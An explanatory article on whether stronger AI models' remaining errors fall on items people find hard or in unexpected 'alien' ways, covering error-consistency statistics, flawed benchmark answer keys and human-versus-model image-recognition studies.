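# Whether stronger AI models fail on problems people find hard or in ways people would not expect

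## What does it mean for a model to fail on hard problems or in alien ways?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models and people often take the same tests and are usually compared by score, which does not show which questions each got wrong. Two solvers can each score 95 percent without missing any of the same questions, and someone who knows how one of them fails would then be poor at predicting the other's errors. As AI models improve they make fewer errors, but researchers disagree about whether the remaining errors fall mainly on problems people also find hard or on problems people find easy and would not think to check.

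The answer matters to anyone deciding which outputs a person should check, because hardly anyone can read everything a model produces. If errors are concentrated in difficult cases, a hospital or a law firm can send those cases to a specialist and let the rest through. If they aren't, the specialist will be reviewing the wrong cases. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on uneven AI performance, similarly argues that a model's benefit to users depends on its average quality and on whether they can tell where it is reliable.

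### Terms

An *item* is one test case, such as an image, a question or a task. It is *humanly hard* if many people in the relevant group get it wrong or need a long time, and *humanly easy* if few get it wrong or it takes them little time. The choice of group matters, since a radiologist may need only ten seconds to read a chest X-ray that most adults would get wrong. An item can also be hard by one measure and easy by the other. Nobody finds it confusing to add two forty-digit numbers on paper, but it takes a while and mistakes are easy to make.

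An *alien failure* is an error on an item that people find easy, or a wrong answer that people would rarely give. A *residual error* is one that a system still makes once its overall accuracy is high.

Before asking which problems models fail on, researchers need to check that the failures are real. They often call a benchmark (a standard test) "saturated" once models reach 90 to 95 percent on it, and attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked that assumption on parts of fifteen such benchmarks. They gave the questions to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions and answer keys accounted for more than half of the apparent failures. One arithmetic problem began with fourteen bags of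 cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer key gave 2. A model that correctly answered 14 would have been marked wrong on a primary-school question, so a bad answer key can make a model appear to fail in an alien way when it hasn't.

Real failures remained after the cleaning, though. Most of the models, which were current in January 2025, failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", answering as if "it" meant the pen.

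### Which items, what kind of answer, and who would notice

People who discuss alien failure tend to conflate three questions: which problems a model gets wrong, what kind of wrong answer it gives, and whether a person would notice the error.

Comparing which items a model and people get wrong requires only a record for each of which answers were right and wrong on the same test. *Error consistency* measures how far two such records agree beyond chance, without using the content of the wrong answers.

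Judging whether a model fails in alien ways requires a standard for what human mistakes look like. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) uses a simple one for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. An error is human-like if the wrong class is in the same broad category as the right one, and non-human if it is in a different category. For example, mistaking a terrier for a spaniel is a human-like error, but mistaking it for a lorry is non-human. This rule is only a proxy because it doesn't use people's actual answers for the same inputs.

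How easily people notice a failure is separate from how alien it is. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which sets out a method for finding potential harms before anyone builds a system, treats ease of detection separately from severity. A spelling mistake in a word processor is easy to spot, while a fake citation in a legal motion is hard to catch. A bizarre answer is often obvious to whoever reads it, while an ordinary-looking slip may survive several readings. But a bizarre answer to an easy question may still go unnoticed, because perhaps nobody reads it.

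These distinctions matter because the answers don't always agree. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two openly available language models on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation, was only 0.30 to 0.34. The correlation between the models, one of which ran at three levels of reasoning effort, was 0.49 to 0.82.

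The wrong answers people and models gave, however, had much in common. LeGris and colleagues searched automatically for small programs that reproduce each wrong answer, and found that both people and models tended to settle on a rule simpler than the right one, often one that fit only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver should paint the least common shape red. The most frequent human error was to paint the rightmost shape, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. For the two model set-ups that were more accurate than people, a statistical classifier could not reliably tell the model's errors from human ones.

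The search recovered only about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 percent of the models' errors. Because it looked for programs close to the correct one, it was most likely to miss the strangest answers, from both people and models. The result therefore shows that people and models can fail on different items and still make similar mistakes, but not how many of the models' mistakes are alien.

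Arithmetic is a second case of the same split. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested 2025 models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits each. Every model lost accuracy as the numbers grew, including models strong enough for advanced mathematics, though one that could run computer code did much better. Most of the errors would be familiar to anyone who has learned long addition. The models misaligned the two numbers, or got a carry wrong where a column came to 9 or 10. These two types made up 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits digits into groups of three before the model receives them. So the errors resemble human ones, but where they occur seems to depend partly on a software detail that doesn't affect a person adding on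 paper.

### Fewer alien failures, and a larger share of them

An invented example helps distinguish counts from proportions. Suppose an older model A and a newer model B both attempt the same 1,000 cases, of which 200 are hard for people and 800 are easy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 200 hard cases | 60 (30% of them) | 8 (4% of them) |
| Errors on the 800 easy cases | 40 (5% of them) | 12 (1.5% of them) |
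| All errors | 100 | 20 |
| Share of errors that fall on easy cases | 40% | 60% |

With Model B, alien errors became rarer but made up a larger share of the errors that remained. Errors on easy cases fell from 40 to 12, while their share of all errors rose from 40 to 60 percent. This share rises whenever errors on hard cases shrink by a larger factor than errors on easy ones, and here they fell by factors of 7.5 and 3.3 respectively. Someone who uses the model all day will therefore see fewer absurd mistakes than before, although any particular mistake they investigate is now more likely to be on a case that looked safe.

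Model B still has a higher error rate on hard cases (4 percent) than on easy ones (1.5 percent). If difficulty made no difference, 16 of its 20 errors would fall on easy cases, because 80 percent of the cases are easy. Only 12 did. Most of model B's errors are therefore on easy cases, but a disproportionate number are on hard ones. A writer who reports only the share of errors can present the same model as evidence for either view.

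The example's count of 12 alien failures is a minimum, because it includes only errors outside the hard cases, and an outlandish answer to a hard case would be alien too. Twenty errors is also a small sample. If errors were unrelated to difficulty, 8 or more of the 20 would still fall on hard cases about 3% of the time. With ten errors in the same proportion, 4 or more would fall on hard cases about 12% of the time. Better models make fewer errors, so it takes a larger test to tell where their errors fall.

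### Reasons for each view

The main reason to expect people and models to struggle with the same problems is that some problems are harder for any solver, because they take more steps, offer less evidence, or have more tempting wrong answers. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) formalizes the related idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that solve one will probably resemble each other. Its theorems cover the internal representations of neural networks that solve a hard task with little to spare. They don't cover errors, so inferring similar mistakes from similar representations requires an extra assumption. The principle also allows solutions to easy tasks to differ widely, which fits less well with the expectation of shared difficulty.

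Models also learn from human work. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) point out in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models' training data is largely human behaviour, recorded as text, images and other digital traces. A model that learns from what people wrote could well pick up their misconceptions and do worst where they wrote little of use.

As models improve, their errors become more similar, as both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) report. These shared errors may reflect weaknesses that people lack rather than a common core of hard problems. *Great Models Think Alike* found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, and in the puzzles of LeGris and colleagues, the models agreed with each other far more than with people.

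The case for alien failure starts from the differences between models and people in input, training and memory. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that limits on time, computation and communication shape human minds, and that machines need not work under any of them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as many words as a person would produce by talking without a break for 5,000 years. A computer with a huge table of shortest paths can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest people need about 50, because they work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, that are simple enough to keep in mind. If such limits are what make a problem hard for people, there is no particular reason to expect the same problem to be hard for a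 machine without them.

Humans and machines also receive different inputs. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that human sight is sharp only at the centre of gaze, while a vision system may receive an image that is equally sharp throughout. He adds that limited memory makes English speakers lose track of a sentence with several clauses nested inside each other, even though they know the grammar.

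Language models are first trained to predict the next word, and this can affect their performance on tasks where prediction should be irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely string of words and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same.

Although their remark about training data supports the other side, Mineault and colleagues belong on this one. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but most often filled it with impossible positions. Mineault and colleagues write that a novice programmer might struggle with the movable pieces but would at least check that the endgames work. They call the error "alien" and add that a later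 model may well not make it.

Firestone warns that a strange failure may come from the conditions of the test, for example when a vision system has to pick from a fixed list of labels while a person can say anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the point to language models, which may assign the right probabilities to the possible answers even when they cannot answer in the required format. The cause of a failure matters a great deal for claims about what a model is capable of, but less to the person who receives the output, since the answer is wrong either way.

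### The claim that AI mistakes do not cluster

Schneier and Sanders (2025) give a well-known statement of the alien view in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a short essay in *IEEE Spectrum*. They write that human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge. Someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make more, and will often say "I don't know" when asked about calculus. Society has built its safeguards around this pattern, including double-entry bookkeeping and counting surgical instruments. AI errors, by contrast, come "at seemingly random times, without any clustering around particular topics". A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

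The essay gives no error counts, so its claim is best treated as a hypothesis. Schneier and Sanders write "particular topics", which a United Nations University blog post later changed to "difficult topics". These claims differ because a model could be weak in one subject and still fail equally often on that subject's easy and hard questions. The comparison of calculus with cabbages suggests that Schneier and Sanders also had difficulty in mind. Taken literally, their claim predicts equal error rates on hard and easy cases, which for model B would mean 4 errors on hard cases and 16 on easy ones. A weaker claim, that many of the remaining errors fall where nobody expects them, would be consistent with the actual figures of 8 and 12.

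"Random" is also ambiguous. It can mean that errors are scattered over topics, or that a model gets the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this inconsistency between attempts as the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than constant bias, and found that this fraction grew the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Their result does not confirm that errors are scattered over topics, because a model can be erratic from run to run and still fail mostly on hard items. It is more relevant to a remedy that *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* recommends, which is to ask a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combine the answers. That can help with errors that change from one attempt to the next, but not with errors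 the model makes every time.

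## How is the overlap between human and machine errors measured?

If a person and a model both score 90 percent on a test, they will agree on most items because both are usually right. A useful measure of overlap has to discount that agreement. The standard measure is error consistency, or κ (kappa). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted it in *Beyond accuracy* from a statistic that social scientists and doctors use to check whether two raters agree.

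### Deriving error consistency

From the record of which items each observer got right and wrong, researchers calculate three quantities.

1. Observed agreement is the fraction of items on which both were right or both were wrong.
2. Chance agreement is the fraction on which they would agree if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p1 and p2, both are right with probability p1·p2 and both are wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Chance agreement is the sum, p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).
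3. κ is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest amount there could be:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, two observers who each score 90 percent would agree on 82 percent of items by chance. If they actually agree on 91 percent, they exceed chance by 9 points out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they were right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a negative κ means that they agreed less often than chance predicts.

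The invented models A and B from the earlier example can be compared with a person who gets exactly the 200 hard cases wrong, for an accuracy of 80 percent. Model A and the person are both wrong on 60 cases and both right on 760, so they agree on 82 percent. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so κ is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. The table adds a model C, which is as accurate as model B but makes all 20 of its errors on hard cases.

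| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 200 hard cases | 60 | 8 | 20 |
| Errors on the 800 easy cases | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| Observed agreement with the person | 0.820 | 0.796 | 0.820 |
| Chance agreement | 0.740 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| κ | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Highest κ possible at these accuracies | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of errors on hard cases | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Model C never fails on an easy case, yet its κ is half that of model A, which fails on 40 of them. This happens because unequal accuracies force disagreement. The person is wrong 200 times and model C only 20 times, so the person must get at least 180 cases wrong that the model gets right. Geirhos and colleagues show that observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|, which is 0.82 here, and model C is at that limit.

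The last row of the table shows more directly where each model's errors fall. Hard cases make up 20 percent of the test, and all three models are above that base rate. Model C is furthest above it and model B is closest to it, whereas κ ranks model A first.

A little algebra shows where the two measures part. Let b be the fraction of items the person gets wrong, e the fraction the model gets wrong, and h the share of the model's errors that fall on items the person also gets wrong. Then

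κ = 2e(h − b) / (b + e − 2be)

The term (h − b) measures how far the model's errors lean towards the person's hard cases. κ multiplies this by e, the model's error rate, so κ shrinks as the model improves even if the share of its errors on hard cases stays the same. A model that always makes 60 percent of its errors on hard cases would have a κ of 0.31 with 100 errors, 0.08 with 20 errors and 0.04 with 10. Someone who sees only the falling κ might conclude that the model's errors had become less like the person's, when the model had only made fewer of them.

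The share of errors also has a drawback, because it can depend on where researchers decide "hard" begins. κ needs no such cut-off because it compares two sets of answers directly.

### Similar errors are not proof of similar strategies

Geirhos and colleagues introduced κ mainly to find out whether people and image classifiers work in the same way. Two observers with the same strategy should find the same items difficult and make errors on them, so if their errors fall on different items, their strategies probably differ. Similar errors don't prove that the strategies are the same, because different procedures can give the same output, as quicksort and mergesort do when they put a list in order.

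Observers may also fail together because of the items themselves. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) point out that a system's accuracy on an item can depend heavily on how uncertain the item is. If a tenth of the photographs in a test are too blurred to make out, any two observers will tend to fail on those, and κ will be positive even if they work in very different ways. This makes it harder for a researcher to infer shared strategies from κ, but it helps someone decide which outputs to check, because the system is more likely to fail on items that people also find hard.

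Two observers who share a strategy will make consistent errors only if those errors come from the strategy and not from momentary slips. For example, two people might read X-rays in exactly the same way but each lose concentration now and then. If those lapses caused all their errors, the error consistency (κ) between them would be about 0.

A model's agreement with people should be judged against how well people agree with each other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that a raw model–human score means little without this baseline, and they divide each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people on the same kind of images. If two people typically reach a κ of 0.4 with each other, a model that reaches 0.3 with them is at three quarters of the human level, which is much better than 0.3 looks on its own. The comparison is still imperfect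 because two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a very strong model do, so the maximum possible κ is usually higher for the two people.

### How accuracy and sample size limit κ

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. Imagine that on each item the second observer copies the first observer's result with some fixed probability, and otherwise answers independently. If the two observers are equally accurate, κ is exactly the probability of copying. A κ of 0.5 then means that the results look as if one observer had copied half of them from the other. (Nobody has to copy anything for this to be a useful description.)

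If the accuracies differ, κ is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. When the models copy the person from the example, the factor is 1.23 for model A and 1.51 for models B and C. The copying probabilities are then 25 percent for model A, 2.5 percent for B and 10 percent for C.

Model C is like a solver who copies the person's result on a tenth of the cases and gets the rest right. A tenth of the person's 200 errors is 20, which is all the errors model C makes. Copying more would make it less accurate, which is why its κ can't rise above 0.15.

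If only one observer is perfect, κ is 0 whatever errors the other makes. The two agree whenever the other observer is right, so observed agreement equals that observer's accuracy, p1. Chance agreement is p1 × 1 + (1 − p1) × 0, which is also p1, so the difference is zero. If both observers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined. A κ near 0 may therefore mean that a model fails where people don't, or only that it hardly fails at all.

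Klein and colleagues also show how to estimate the uncertainty in κ by bootstrapping. A researcher draws items at random from the test, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates κ, and repeats this many times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval. For model B, with 1,000 cases and 20 errors, the interval would run from about zero to a little over 0.08, so the data would be consistent with anything from no relationship to human difficulty to one twice as strong as the estimate.

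In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the intervals were still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. The estimates were also too low when accuracy was near 100 percent and there were few trials, because some resampled tests contained no errors by one observer, and each of those tests contributed a κ of 0, as described above.

As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer and aiming for an accuracy of about 75 percent, and no more than 90. They also recommend choosing items that people get right half the time, because the mismatch factor is then 1 and κ is the copying probability for any model. This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove the limit on it. A model with 98 percent accuracy can't have a κ above 0.04 when compared with people who are right half the time.

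The advice is sound for comparing vision models, but it leaves a problem for studying residual errors, because κ doesn't work well for a system that makes few errors. One solution is to make the test harder, for example by adding noise or blur to images, until the model fails often enough to measure. Xu and colleagues recommend challenging conditions for this reason in their 2026 paper. But errors on blurred photographs may follow a different pattern from the rare errors on clear ones, so the results may not carry over. The alternative is to use many more items of the original kind. A test of 10,000 cases like those in the example would give model B about 200 errors, enough to estimate the share on hard cases fairly well.

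### Whether they give the same wrong answer

κ uses only right and wrong, so it can't tell apart a model that mistakes a bear for a cat and one that mistakes a bear for a book. Xu and colleagues give this example in their 2024 paper and propose a second measure, *misclassification agreement*, to deal with it. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students miss the same question, that alone doesn't reveal much about what they believe. If they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading.

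To calculate misclassification agreement, a researcher keeps only the items that both observers got wrong and applies the κ formula to the labels they chose. Observed agreement is now the fraction of these items on which they gave the same wrong label. Chance agreement depends on how often each observer uses each label. Suppose the task in the example is to sort images into 16 categories, and model A and the person give the same wrong label on 24 of the 60 images they both miss. Observed agreement is then 0.40. If each spreads its wrong answers evenly over the 16 labels, chance agreement is 1/16, or 0.0625. Misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625), or 0.36.

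The two measures can give different results. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that people shown images with strongly reduced contrast largely got the same images wrong but agreed much less on what they mistook them for.

Misclassification agreement leaves out every item that the person gets right. This would exclude all 12 of model B's errors on easy cases, which are the alien failures a user would worry about, and leave only 8 items, too few for any conclusion. The measure is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because there is only one wrong answer, so two observers who are both wrong must agree.

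Xu and colleagues therefore offer a third measure, *class-level error similarity*, which compares how often each observer mistakes one class for another, across all of that observer's errors. It includes errors that only one observer made, and it can be used even if the two saw different images. However, it can't show whether they failed on the same images.

### Ranking items by difficulty

Another measure, the *item difficulty correlation*, compares how hard each item is for people and for models. A researcher calculates what fraction of a large group of people get each item right, does the same for many models or many runs of one model, and then checks how closely the two rankings match. LeGris and colleagues used a correlation of this kind to compare people and models on grid puzzles.

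Geirhos and colleagues chose not to use correlation because they do not consider it a suitable measure of agreement. They also criticize earlier work for averaging over people before comparing errors image by image, which hides how individuals behave. Both objections make sense if the aim is to find out whether a model behaves like a particular person, but they matter less if the aim is to predict which items a model will fail on. Suppose people succeed on three items 90, 60 and 30 percent of the time, and a model succeeds 99, 95 and 80 percent of the time. They often disagree about the third item, since people usually get it wrong and the model usually gets it right. But the order of difficulty is the same, so anyone who knew the human figures would know which item to check first.

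A ranking can also preserve more information about difficulty than a simple majority rule. The rule would count both an item that 55 percent of people get right and one that 99 percent get right as "easy," but a failure on the second is much more surprising.

For near-perfect models, though, the correlation has much the same problem as κ. If model B attempts each case once, 980 of the 1,000 cases tie for easiest. Even model C, whose errors all fall on hard cases, would have a correlation of only 0.29 with the single person in the example, because it gets most of the hard cases right. Running the model many times helps if it sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds on the same item, since its success rates then vary more between items, but it doesn't help with items that the model gets right every time. A correlation also summarizes the whole test, so it can be fairly high even when the model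 fails completely on a handful of items that everybody finds easy.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measures assume that the answer key is right. Vendrow and colleagues found that the key is often wrong on the few benchmark questions that models still fail, and these errors can change the measures substantially.

Suppose that the key for the 1,000 cases is wrong on 20 easy ones, and that model B and the person both answer those correctly. Model B now appears to make 40 errors, half of which aren't real. What happens next depends on how researchers decide which cases are hard for people:

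- If they use something other than the key, such as how long people take, the 20 faulty cases count as easy. Only 8 of the 40 apparent errors are then on hard cases. That is 20 percent, the same as the base rate, so model B's errors seem to have nothing to do with difficulty.
- If they grade the person with the same faulty key, the person also appears to get the 20 cases wrong. Now 28 of the 40 apparent errors, or 70 percent, are on cases that the person "failed", and κ rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

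The true share is 40 percent. The same 20 mistakes in the answer key can therefore make model B look either less or more like people than it is. This distortion grows as models improve. If model A also answered the 20 cases correctly, only one in six of its apparent errors would be due to the key, compared with half of model B's.

Careful review can change which of a model's answers count as mistakes. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that vision researchers have used as a benchmark for over a decade. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one of the best models of the time made on a 20,000-image subset. Five reviewers discussed the images they disagreed about and looked things up where necessary. In one case, the model had labelled a plain yellow car a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from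 a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and concluded that the model was right.

The panel decided that 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44 percent, were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the original labels. That left 378 real mistakes and raised the model's accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 percent.

About 40 percent of the real mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Cleaning the labels therefore removed many apparent mistakes, but strange ones remained. A second, more accurate model made 249 mistakes, of which 36 percent were major. It made fewer major mistakes than the first model (about 89 compared with about 154), but the difference in their share of all mistakes was small enough that it could be due to chance.

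There are two reasons for caution about the 40 percent. The five reviewers judged what people would find obvious, but didn't test whether ordinary people make the same mistakes. They also reviewed only images on which a model disagreed with the label. Reviews of this kind, including Vendrow and colleagues', are good at finding answers that were wrongly counted as failures, but they miss cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way.

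Tests of programming ability can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a problem, and its code has to pass tests that the model can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks (about 82). The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions because they differed in some detail. In one task, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

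Those 82 tasks are about 16 percent of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the best model was failing on about 19 percent. Subtracting one from the other would not show how many real failures were left, because the overlap is unknown and models were passing some tasks that they shouldn't have been able to. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and takes this as a sign that the model had been trained on the projects' code or release notes. In one case, the model's reasoning included the software version in which the required detail had appeared. A task that is nearly impossible for a skilled person can therefore be easy for a model for reasons unrelated to ability.

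OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, compared with only 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. By then the best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so they must have been passing at least about a third of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

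Errors in the tests themselves may be worst on the hardest tests, because so few people can check the answers. FrontierMath, published by the research organization Epoch AI, is a collection of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42 percent. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

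The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement. A benchmark can therefore show which model is better and still be unreliable for studying where the best one fails. A faulty problem lowers every model's score by about the same amount, so the order hardly changes. But it also appears among the best model's failures, and a mathematician may need days to distinguish it from the real ones.

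## In image recognition, have better models come to err where people err?

Better image-recognition models have only partly come to err where people err. The classifiers that researchers compared with people in 2020 tended to fail on different images from people. Some later models' errors are closer to people's, mainly on the kinds of image where people used to be well ahead. But as of March 2026, no model in these comparisons agreed with people as well as people agree with each other. Most of the evidence comes from distorted images, because models make too few errors on clear photographs for κ to be informative.

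### Sixteen networks in 2020

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency and used it to compare people with sixteen convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Such networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, detect small local patterns and combine them into larger ones.

The test images, taken from an earlier experiment, were black silhouettes, line drawings, and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another (a cat with an elephant's skin, for example). Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

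On the line drawings and the cue-conflict images, κ between networks and people was close to zero, and networks with higher ImageNet scores did no better than weaker ones. These are some of the average values for the cue-conflict images:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 |

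ResNet-50 is a later and more accurate network than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. CORnet-S was modelled on the primate visual system, but its errors were almost the same as ResNet-50's. Every pair of people agreed with each other more than any person agreed with CORnet-S.

Two networks typically agreed more closely on which images they got wrong than two people did, even when the networks differed in depth and in how their layers were connected. So the networks shared a set of hard images, but that set had little to do with what people found hard. A second network would have been a poor check on the first, since it would have missed many of the same images.

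Silhouettes were an exception, because κ with people rose with a network's ImageNet accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, κ fell as accuracy rose, but this is weak evidence that better models err less like people on everyday images. Only two people took that test, and both they and the networks were right about 96 percent of the time. At that accuracy, κ can fall simply because errors are rare.

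### 52 models and 17 sets of distorted images

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collecting 85,120 responses from 90 people in a darkened laboratory. The 17 sets of images included sketches, blurred and rotated photographs, and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. The 52 models included 24 standard convolutional networks and five vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates all of them to each other. Some models were trained on about a million images and others on hundreds of millions.

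The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets. They still tended to fail on different images than people did, while most models continued to agree closely with each other.

The average over all 17 sets combines two different patterns. On five of them (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more accurate than models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. Models trained on more data had both higher accuracy and higher κ. On the other twelve sets, where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not err more like people.

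Part of this difference may arise because unequal accuracies lower the maximum possible κ. If a person gets 75 percent of the images right, the maximum is 1 for a model that also gets 75 percent right, 0.58 for one at 55 percent and 0.27 for one at 95 percent. The maximum therefore rises as a model catches up with people and falls as it moves ahead of them. The flat results on the twelve sets give no evidence of convergence, but they don't rule it out.

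The results on the five sets are more encouraging, though they have the same problem in reverse, since some of the increase in κ could come from the models' accuracy getting closer to people's. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because on sketches a few models agreed with people more than with standard networks, which a closer match in accuracy wouldn't easily produce.

### What the models learn from

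Geirhos and colleagues also looked at why so many models fail on the same images. They compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on versions of those photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but only 0.10 between the two ResNet-50s. On silhouettes the difference was small (0.71 and 0.67), but the training images mattered more than the design on all five image sets in this comparison.

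Their tentative explanation is that models learn shortcuts, cues that happen to predict the right label in the training images. If most photographs of cows include grass, for example, a model can do well by detecting grass. Different networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcuts and then fail on the same images when those cues no longer predict the label. People rely less on such cues, so they fail on different images.

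If that is right, more varied training data should bring a model's errors closer to people's. But a large amount of data was not enough by itself. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall but had a low κ with them. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text, made the errors closest to people's.

The researchers tested whether CLIP's advantage came from better labels. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a standard network on the result, but the new labels did not improve the network. A version of CLIP built on a standard convolutional network also did badly on distorted images, so learning from text was not sufficient either. The advantage seems to come from some combination of CLIP's design and its training, which the experiments didn't fully separate.

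Making a model more human-like in one respect can make it worse in another. Adversarial training trains networks on images with small changes designed to fool them. Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training made networks rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. But it also made them more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and turning an image by 90 degrees caused a 50 percent drop in accuracy. Someone who knew only that these networks had become more robust would be unlikely to expect these failures.

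### How much of this survives re-analysis

The 2021 study collected many responses but spread them over many conditions. Typically only four to six people saw each image set, and each condition (one type of distortion at one strength) had 160 to 640 images. In 2025, Klein and colleagues resampled the data to calculate confidence intervals for every model.

The main result still held, as people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people, by roughly 0.2 in κ. Most differences between models did not hold up, because each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. But the broad order was fairly stable. When Klein and colleagues ranked the models again in each resampled dataset, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original (Kendall's τ, where 1 is an identical order).

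They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how closely they resemble primates in brain activity and behaviour. One of its measures uses these human data. A version of CLIP ranked first for error consistency, but any of the top ten models could have been second.

So the difference between a model near the top and one near the bottom is probably real, but this benchmark has far too little data to show that one recent model fails in slightly more human ways than another. The size of the gap between humans and machines is also less certain than its existence, because part of the gap may come from mismatched accuracies.

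### Sorting images by how hard people find them

A benchmark that averages over 17 kinds of distortion mixes images that people find slightly difficult with images that they can barely recognize. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues separated these using the human responses from the 2021 study. For each of 65 conditions, they measured how much less accurate people were than on undistorted images. Blurred images and images with only the fine detail left look very different, but they fall at the same point on this scale when their distortions are strong enough to make them about equally hard for people.

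The conditions fell into four groups: about as easy as undistorted images, moderately harder, much harder, and so distorted that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the last group when comparing models because errors on those images mean little.

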